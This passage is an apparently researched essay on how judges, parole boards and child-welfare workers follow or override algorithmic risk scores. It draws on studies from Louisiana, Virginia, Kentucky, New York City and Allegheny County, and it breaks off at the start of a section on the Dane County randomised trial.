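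Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was serving 20 years on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment, and had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him that his moderate rating had made him ineligible. He closely fits the standard case for a downward override, a person whose physical condition makes the score misleading, but under the rule the board cannot consider his condition.

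In 2021, the board had heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score and a similar record. A prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His case shows that a hearing can give the board information beyond the score, such as the warden's account. It does not show that the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate rating never reoffend.

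A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News found that the board held 714 hearings in the first two years of Governor Jeff Landry's term, down from 1,785 in the previous two years. The number of people paroled fell from 858 to 185. At its earlier rate, the board would have paroled about 343 people in those 714 hearings, so the drop in hearings accounts for most of the drop in paroles.

The score is only one cause. The 2024 law also requires a unanimous vote, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. The board's director says earlier reforms had already led to the release of many people with less serious offences, leaving more difficult cases.

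Nobody can yet say whether the rule has made parole decisions more accurate, because the people it excludes remain in prison. In figures from before the law, 22.2% of people released on parole had reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of those released at the end of their sentences. The board may have been good at choosing whom to release, or parole supervision may have reduced reoffending.

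The law still lets board members refuse to release someone with a low rating, but they cannot release someone with a moderate one. Human review can therefore only make the result stricter, as Ontario's staff did in 94.1% of their overrides.

The rule mainly affects people who were already in prison, because the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) ended parole, with some exceptions, for crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024. Lawmakers amended the eligibility rules again with *Act No. 158* (2025). *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, May 2026) still described the board as having lost most of its power to an algorithm.

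### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The clearest evidence that reviewers can catch wrong scores comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect, helped by a tool that uses administrative records to estimate the risk to the children. Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused errors in calculating some inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases.

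In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a fault in the tool's score calculations to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. The researchers also found that the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial and socio-economic disparities.

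Hotline workers probably did better than the prison and probation staff because their calls gave them information the score did not use. A caller may describe an injury or an empty kitchen, which gives the worker reason to doubt a low score based on old records. A probation officer has already used much of what they know to fill in the assessment, so an override may count the same facts twice.

The test was also easier in one respect, because a score counted as wrong if the fault had distorted it, so the workers only had to notice that something did not fit the case. The result does not show that they could improve on a correctly calculated score, or recognise one based on the wrong base rate. Many of the errors were mild, which limited the harm from following them but made them harder to spot.

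De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are common and that the county was unusual in disclosing this one. Courts and prisons may have had similar faults that nobody has studied.

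## Court records and interviews on how often judges depart from scores, and why

Ontario's prison and probation staff changed a tool's risk level in about 15% of cases. Judges seem to depart from scores much more often. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky have rejected the recommendation attached to a low score more often than they followed it, and judges in New York City reject it in most violent felony cases. Court records also show which defendants benefit from these departures, and interviews help explain why judges make them.

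### Virginia's checkbox

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state wanted a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could keep them out of prison or jail. The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions. From July 2002, judges across the state saw the result as a ticked box, "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines. Following the recommendation was called diversion. It meant probation instead of jail, or probation or a short jail term instead of prison.

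Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but that it brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Their 2019 working paper of the same title compares otherwise very similar people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

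The box therefore influenced judges, but they followed only 44% of recommendations for diversion. Judges could easily ignore a recommendation because it only added diversion to the permitted options. They had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but not for the usual jail or prison sentence, which still complied.

Judges also responded to an empty box. They became more lenient with people who had low scores and harsher with people who had high ones, and these effects cancelled out, so incarceration did not fall overall. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), writing about Virginia and Kentucky for the American Constitution Society, report that 81% of eligible people went to prison or jail before the change and 82% afterwards.

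The researchers found no robust evidence that crime fell, although moving prison places from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced it. In their main analysis, the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. The tool did have some ability to predict reoffending. Among people who were not incarcerated, the riskiest tenth reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than the safest tenth.

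Judges departed from the scores partly because they were reluctant to lock up young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous incarcerations. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score and recommended sentence. The tool still raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 percentage points.

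Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges were misjudging young people's risk, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The records don't show what the judges believed, but other departures from the scores are also consistent with mercy. Judges were more likely to divert unemployed people than employed people with the same score, although the tool counts unemployment as a sign of higher risk.

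The departures also differed by race. Among people not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. The researchers found no significant difference among people who were recommended for diversion. Statewide, they found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

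The gap did widen among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tool, whose sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and these judges were also more likely to spare white defendants with high scores.

The box had its strongest effect in the first two years. After that, the difference between people on either side of the cutoff was usually too small to distinguish from chance. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk people in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. They may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or they may have paid less attention once the training ended. One judge, asked about risk assessment in another study, replied, "I also don't go to psychics." In a survey of Virginia judges that the working paper cites, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's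 results.

Some of these departures may have been prosecutors' decisions that a judge merely approved. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence as part of the deal.

### Kentucky before and after a recommendation

Kentucky's experience helps separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phones a judge, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets a bail decision within minutes. In 2011, the state's tool used 12 questions, listed in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*. A total of 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges heard only the level. Someone with a pending case (7 points), a past missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) had 13 points and was moderate risk. A prior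 felony conviction would have added one point and made that person high risk.

A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the risk level. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

Judges would have released every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant if they had always followed the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that the release rate for this group rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge released 37% of the group without money bail, but some judges released more than 70% this way and others almost none.

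The Intercept (2020) reported a larger early effect, a 13-point rise in the share of people released without posting bail. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Many of the people judges newly excused from bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to test whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions when the prediction stays the same. The study covers about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula did not change. Before the law, officers could already tell judges the risk level, so if judges use a recommendation only as information about risk, adding one should have made no difference.

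The law still raised the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, for which it recommended nothing. The share started at 31%, so this was an increase of about 50%.

Some of this increase may have come from judges who had not asked about the risk level until the law required them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges were using the level in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, those near the line between moderate and high risk. Judges had rarely been lenient in these cases, so the increase was only about 5 or 6 percentage points, and most of these defendants still had to post bail.

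A further check was limited to defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for this group too, even though a judge hardly needs a tool to see that such defendants are low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made judges less afraid of blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money bail when

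chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a wrong release > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge would suffer 10 units of criticism for a wrong release. Money bail would lead to detention half the time, which would carry a penalty of 3 units for the judge. The judge's expected penalty is 2 units for release without bail and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money. If the legislature has recommended release, it will share the blame for a bad outcome. If that cuts the judge's criticism from 10 units to 6, the expected penalty for release falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant without bail even though the estimated risk is the same.

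The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. The judges may instead have felt they should respect a policy set by elected lawmakers, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The study also had less than three months of data from before the law. It provides stronger evidence that the recommendation changed decisions than of why it did.

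Albright's result also seems to conflict with the fading effect that Stevenson and Doleac found, but the recommendation could have continued to help lower-risk defendants while release rates fell overall. Albright compared lower-risk defendants with high-risk ones, so the comparison would not show a move towards strictness that affected both groups equally.

An earlier draft of the study, Albright (2024), found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it, not because individual judges treated the two groups differently. A statewide policy can therefore widen a racial gap if judges follow it less often in places where more Black defendants live.

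### New York City

New York City's tool predicts whether a person will attend every court date. Before the first hearing, staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview the defendant and look up their record. They then send the judge and both lawyers one of three recommendations: release on recognisance (a promise to return, with no bail or supervision), "consider all options", or no release on recognisance.

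*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a report from the Data Collaborative for Justice, compared the assessment's recommendations with judges' decisions at 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023.

| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognisance | Judges granted it, all cases | Judges granted it when recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
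| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 29% must have received supervised release. When judges depart from this tool's recommendation, therefore, they often send the defendant home with extra conditions.

Goh and colleagues consider many of the departures unjustified. New York law requires judges to choose the restrictions needed to bring a person back to court, and forbids them to set bail because they think someone is dangerous. A violent charge does not predict missed court dates, and when the tool recommended release and the judge granted it, 90% of people attended every date.

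The 90% figure calls for caution because it covers only people judges released, so it has the selective labels problem. The law also requires judges to consider facts that the tool leaves out, including any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who weighs those facts may be following the law, even if the facts have little to do with court attendance.

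The tool recommended release at similar rates for Black (87%), Hispanic (88%) and white (85%) people. But in violent felony cases, judges followed those recommendations for 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people. They set bail for 44% of Black people, 39% of Hispanic people and 29% of white people.

About half of the gap between Black and white people disappeared when the researchers accounted for other differences between cases, but Black people were still 9 percentage points less likely to be released on recognisance. Judges were less likely to follow the recommendation for people with past convictions, past warrants or unstable housing. The tool's score already reflects criminal history and housing, so judges were probably counting them twice, as online participants seemed to do in Green and Chen's experiment. The remaining gap could come from bias or from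 facts missing from the data.

Adherence also varied by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed a recommendation for release 72% of the time in the Bronx and 58% in Brooklyn, but only 39–43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For most charges, Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people whom the tool did not recommend for release. They were more lenient overall, which explains why they followed the tool more often when it recommended release and departed from it more often when it did not.

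The researchers could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations. Judges may have been responding mainly to prosecutors, who make their own bail requests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### Caseload, seriousness and blame

The sociologist Esthappan interviewed 27 judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). They were 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large US criminal courts, which the article identifies only by region. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court. Few of the judges accepted or rejected risk scores outright. They used scores when doing so helped with a problem and set them aside otherwise.

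Judges sometimes had little time to review the papers because they received them only as the case was called. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it. But he finds the score most useful when he is in a hurry, because he can turn straight to the number without reading the whole file. Another judge, Williams, found very high and very low scores helpful, but not those in the middle.

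Judges also departed from scores because they weighed the facts of a case differently. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old whose long record produced a high score, but who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. She rejected the recommendation for strict conditions. In another hearing, the defendant had a low score but was accused of a violent felony involving a gun with a high-capacity magazine. Garcia interrupted his lawyer and ordered detention.

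Garcia may have been right both times, since a tool may handle the age of old convictions and the type of weapon badly. However, the New York data on court attendance suggest that a more serious charge does not necessarily mean a higher risk. Esthappan argues that many judges used their moral views of particular charges to decide when to trust a score.

The third problem was blame, because the public sees mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions. Judges in the Southern court tried to avoid any decision that might put them in the next day's newspaper. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes uses a low score to justify a release that a victim opposes. At hearings, judges cited the score when it supported their decision and began with "despite" when it did not.

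A risk score can give a judge political cover for leniency. After Virginia introduced a tool for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, an explanation that several judges had offered them.

Fear of political blame can also lead judges to detain people, because a bad outcome is harder to defend if the judge ignored a high score. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a person given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

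Esthappan concludes that selective use of scores mostly helps judges justify harsh decisions, but the interviews only partly support this. Judge Hall used scores to defend releases, and Albright's results from Kentucky also suggest that scores can support leniency. Whether judges use scores to justify harsh or lenient decisions probably depends on what the tool recommends and whom the judge has to please. Stevenson and Doleac note that jail populations fell sharply in New Jersey after it adopted a risk tool as part of a wider bail reform. Governors appoint judges there, and the governors of that period supported reform, while Kentucky's judges have to win elections. The rest of New Jersey's reform may also explain the difference between the states.

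Esthappan also describes a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. Both figures are far higher than the adherence rate in New York's felony cases. Judges may overestimate their own adherence or have been thinking of minor cases, where the New York adherence rate is 83%.

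In follow-up interviews, judges told DeMichele's team that they valued the scores but doubted their accuracy, and that they used them differently from case to case. The team's 2021 article, *The Intuitive-Override Model*, takes its title from Guthrie and colleagues' model of judging, in which judges first decide by intuition and sometimes override that first impression after more careful thought. A score might therefore help by prompting judges to think again.

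Interviews are limited evidence because judges may not know what influences them, and few would volunteer that they follow a score without thinking. Esthappan's study did not measure whether the judges' accounts matched their decisions.

### Whether courts show automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that this should ease fears of automation bias among lawyers. They cite the tool's shrinking influence in Virginia and frequent overrides in several studies, including the randomised trial in Dane County. Similarly, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers studying these tools tend to assume uncritical reliance without evidence.

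The records show that judges in these places do not approve whatever the tool recommends. Virginia's box also did not gain influence over time, as it should have if judges were becoming steadily more dependent on scores. But an override rate is weak evidence about automation bias, partly because it depends on where policymakers set the cutoff. Kentucky recommended leniency for scores below 14. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched judges' existing practice. With that cutoff, judges would have appeared to agree with the tool much more often without trusting it more.

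Adherence also mixes decisions that the recommendation changed with decisions the judge would have made anyway. If *s* is the share of cases in which the judge would have chosen the recommended option without being told, and *d* is the share of the remaining cases in which the recommendation changes the decision, then

adherence = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*

This assumes that a recommendation never pushes a judge the other way. New York's 83% for misdemeanours could mean that judges ignored the tool and would have released 83% anyway (*s* = 0.83, *d* = 0). It could also mean that they would have released half without the tool and that it changed their decisions in about two-thirds of the other cases (*s* = 0.5, *d* = 0.66).

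Kentucky is unusual because data from before the recommendation allow estimates of both how often judges followed it and how often it changed their decisions. Judges were already lenient in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases, and the law added about 15 points. Adherence was therefore about 46%, but two-thirds of it would have happened without the law. The law changed about 22% of the decisions that would otherwise have been harsh, so a recommendation can influence decisions substantially even when adherence is low.

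Even *d* does not measure automation bias, because a judge who follows a correct score or defers to the legislature's bail policy has not necessarily made a mistake. The most direct test is to observe how judges respond to incorrect scores, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with child welfare workers.

The closest equivalent in court comes from sentencing guidelines. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low affected the sentences judges imposed. Someone could have caught these errors by redoing the calculation, so the judges' response looks much more like automation bias than simple agreement with a recommendation does. But guidelines have more legal authority than risk scores, and judges may have more reason to doubt a prediction than a guideline calculation.

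Judges may also defer in some situations and not in others, which an average rate doesn't show. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. These judges may have been protecting themselves rather than trusting the algorithm, but either way defendants would have benefited equally little from their independent judgement.

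Judge Brown turns to the score when he is rushed, a kind of shortcut that the review found no evidence of. His account alone cannot show how common this is, and neither can court records, which contain the decision but not whether the judge read the file. The record would be the same whether a judge skipped a page describing a threat to a witness or read it and judged it unimportant.

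## Natural experiments that compare judges' overrides with outcomes

Override rates do not show whether judges are right to depart from a score, and the selective labels problem makes it hard to determine this. Economists have partly overcome this problem by studying courts that assign cases to judges largely at random.

### Inferring what detained people would have done

Some courts assign judges by shift, so people arrested at about the same time and place can get different judges for reasons unrelated to their risk. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, and a lenient judge releases some people a strict judge would detain. Researchers can use those people's outcomes to estimate how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

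Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of similar groups of defendants. Of the people they release, 12%, 13% and 14% commit misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again. Extending a straight line through these three points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15% for all defendants.

The same line can be used to estimate the misconduct rate for the people whom the most lenient judge detained. If all 100 defendants were released, 15 would commit misconduct. The 90 people this judge released account for 12.6 of those, which leaves 2.4 among the 10 detained, or 24%.

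Extending a line beyond the data is called extrapolation. It is safer when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then has to extend less far. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used random assignment to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City. They found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates was due to disparate impact, meaning that this part of the gap remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

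### Algorithms and judges in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is a major source of the claim that an algorithm could do better than bail judges. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases and compared decisions based on its predictions with those of judges who had not seen the predictions. The model combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

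In simulations of New York City bail decisions, using the model to choose whom to detain could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, which is the risk New York judges are supposed to consider. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the city could have made these gains while reducing racial disparities.

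The simulations assumed that a court would follow the model exactly, so they don't show what happens when judges can override it. They also don't prove that the judges predicted badly. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant who has small children at home, and the comparison would count that release as a mistake. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test that allows for such differences in judges' values and information.

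The test starts from a judge who predicts accurately, detains everyone above some level of risk, and releases everyone else. No group this judge releases can therefore have a higher misconduct rate than a detained group would have had if released. This is true regardless of how strict the judge is or what the judge has learned in the courtroom.

Suppose 40% of the defendants with long records whom a judge releases miss court, while other judges' cases show that at most 25% of the defendants with short records whom this judge detained would have done so. By releasing more defendants with short records and fewer with long ones, the judge could have had fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail. Researchers can allow for a judge applying different standards to different defendants, such as those of different races, but they have to decide in advance which characteristics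 may affect the standard. If every characteristic may affect it, no pattern of decisions can count as a mistake.

At least 20% of New York City judges failed the test. The true share could be much higher, because the test detects a mistake only when no plausible assumption about what detained people would have done if released could explain the judge's decisions. An earlier draft, Rambachan (2022), covers decisions from 2008 to 2013 and found that these judges distinguished too little between people with very low and very high predicted risk.

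The draft also simulated replacing the decisions of the judges who failed with an algorithm's. Using the algorithm only for defendants at the two extremes never made the results worse, and improved them by up to 20% on a worst-case measure that combined missed court dates with detention. Using it for all their defendants could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to detention. Even judges who make systematic mistakes may therefore know something useful about defendants in the middle.

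### Comparing judges with a tool they can override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a risk score and could override it. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the top score for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

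Judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the people it recommended for detention and detaining 12% of those it recommended for release. The recommendation still influenced them, because the release rate dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed.

Judges may override a tool because they are more or less cautious than its designers, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the disagreement tests their skill at prediction. To isolate it, the researchers calculated for each judge:

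difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both misconduct rates cover only released people. The researchers compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The difference is zero for a judge who accepts the tool's ranking but uses a stricter or more lenient cutoff. Judges had detained some people whom the rule would release, so the researchers estimated the rule's misconduct rate by extrapolating across judges.

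The judges in the table below are invented, but the tool's misconduct rates are the working paper's estimates.

| Judge | Share released | Judge's misconduct rate | Tool's misconduct rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 13% | 11.5% | +1.5 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 16% | 13% | +3 points |
| Lenient | 95% | 14% | 14.5% | −0.5 points |

Defendants released by the strict judge have a lower misconduct rate than those released by the lenient judge, but the strict judge is worse at predicting misconduct. A judge who releases only 69% of defendants should be able to screen out more of the risky ones.

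Out of 1,000 defendants, the moderate judge releases 800, of whom 128 commit misconduct. If the judge had released the 800 people with the lowest risk scores, the number would have been 104. Releasing 800 people at random would also have produced a lower number, about 118, because the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants is 14.7%.

### How often the judges did better

At the same release rate, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Releasing people at random would have done better than 69% of the judges. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the abstract of the published article, which describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the working paper.

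Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool, without changing the judges' release rates, would have prevented about 300 offences or missed court dates a year. A machine-learning model of the kind used in the New York simulations would have lowered the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points, so most of the possible gain would have come from applying a simple score consistently.

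The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool depends little on how the researchers did the analysis. Across their main checks, which changed the extrapolation, the definition of misconduct and the group of defendants, the share ranged from 74% to 98%. The evidence that most judges did worse than random release is much weaker. That share was 92% with a more flexible extrapolation, 41% without an adjustment for the time of the shift, 20% when misconduct meant only missing court, and 14% in felony cases.

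Differences between judges persisted. If a judge's record in the first half of their cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the tool's, the rate in the second half averaged about 0.7 points above it. Giving discretion only to skilled judges would still be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

### What the better judges did differently

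Because of this imprecision, the researchers compared two broad groups. They classed 43 judges as low-skill because each had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the tool, and they classed the other 19 as high-skill. The high-skill group is therefore larger than the 10% of judges who did better than the tool, and it probably includes some who did worse. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

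The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and released similar shares of people at each score. They did not clearly differ in experience, sex, race, political party or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges also responded in much the same way to the facts used in the score. To find out where the groups differed, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. Following these predictions would have produced misconduct rates slightly above the tool's, by 0.2 percentage points for high-skill judges and 0.7 for low-skill judges. In their actual decisions, high-skill judges had lower misconduct rates than the model's predictions would have produced, and low-skill judges had considerably higher ones.

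The researchers conclude that the better judges made good use of information that the formula lacked. Part of the contrast with other judges must be luck, since the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they were trying to explain, but the lasting differences between judges suggest that it was not all luck.

It is less clear what the useful information was. The report that judges received included the person's address, housing and phone number, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. An out-of-state address was a weak predictor of risk, but low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release people from out of state than otherwise similar people. For high-skill judges, the gap was 3 points. However, adding these details to the model explained little of the difference in the two groups' results.

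A survey of 28 of the judges suggests other possibilities. High-skill judges were more likely to give weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances when deciding on money bail, and less likely to give weight to race. These differences are uncertain because the survey covered so few judges.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that in Harris County, Texas, short decision trees using facts such as age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 out of 21 judges. The researchers read the records of a sample of decisions the trees did not reproduce. All of these decisions involved mistakes in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or details that the judge mentioned but the data did not include. A reviewer could use any of these to correct a score, but the study does not show whether the judges' decisions turned out better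 as a result.

The high-skill judges may also have prevented misconduct instead of predicting it. For defendants with the same risk score, they were about 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

About a third of all the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool, measured as the difference in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. High-skill judges tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and fairness seemed to go together. But when the researchers used each judge's exact difference from the tool instead of dividing judges into two skill groups, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and the racial gap.

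### One violent arrest and the next defendants

The study also includes a rare test of whether a vivid event can displace base rates in real judges' decisions. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. One such arrest is almost no evidence about the risk posed by the next defendant, who may be charged with shoplifting.

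Release rates for other defendants nevertheless fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. They fell by 5.6 points in the low-skill group and rose by 0.2 points in the high-skill group. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from NBER, the US research organisation that issued the working paper, includes a graph showing the low-skill group's rate about 12 points below normal in the second shift.

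The extra detentions mostly affected people whom the tool had recommended for release. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 percentage point for white defendants. The misconduct rate among released people hardly changed, so there was no sign that the judges had become better at spotting danger. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement.

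This looks like the error described earlier, in which a disturbing police report makes a judge forget how rare violence is. It is harder to defend here because the disturbing facts are about someone else. A score does not change after a shocking case, so a judge who relied on it more would have avoided the error.

Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, even if a judge still knows that violence is rare. The contrast between high-skill and low-skill judges is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 times in 100. The evidence for the overall fall in release rates is much stronger.

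### What has to be true for the estimates to hold

The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. That assumption is more reasonable in the city studied than in many courts, because its law allows judges to consider facts about a defendant only if they bear on that risk. But a judge might care much more about violence than about missed court dates, or might quietly punish people for serious charges. Then a high misconduct rate could reflect the judge's priorities rather than poor prediction.

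Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. When they counted only violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the tool, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did. Results were similar within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or type of charge. These checks can't rule out every other motive, such as sympathy for a parent. If judges acted on such motives, their decisions would still be worse at preventing misconduct, which is the goal the law sets, but training them to predict better would not help.

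The extrapolation also has to be right. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. Random assignment narrows that range only if the pattern across judges would also hold for a judge who released everyone.

The published figures give some reason for caution. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants was 14.7%, only about 9% of the detained people would have committed misconduct if released. Such a low rate would be surprising, because the detained people had more prior arrests than released people with the same recommendation. If the true rate for all defendants was 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, the rate for detained people would have been about 20%, and the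 judges would on average have done better than chance.

This problem affects the comparison with the tool less, because at most release rates that comparison depends on people with low or moderate scores. Judges released nearly nine in ten of the people the tool recommended for release. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone else, 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

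Money bail also complicates the comparison, because the study counts people as released if they paid and as detained if they could not. Of the people released despite a recommendation of detention, 82% had money bail. If a judge set bail high to keep someone in jail and a relative paid it, the study would record a lenient override even though the judge agreed with the tool. Some of the misconduct blamed on judges' predictions may therefore result from letting people go home if they can pay. But high-skill judges also had better results among people released without money bail, so bail cannot explain the whole difference between the groups.

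The judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the file. They usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, the public defender said little and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who hears both lawyers argue about a defendant's circumstances has more information to add to a score, which is one possible reason why the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had the opposite result.

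## The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

The judges Angelova and colleagues studied all saw a risk score, so nobody could directly observe what they would have decided without one. In Dane County, researchers randomly chose which first hearings would have a score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues, who reported the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022), believed it was the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

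### How the trial worked

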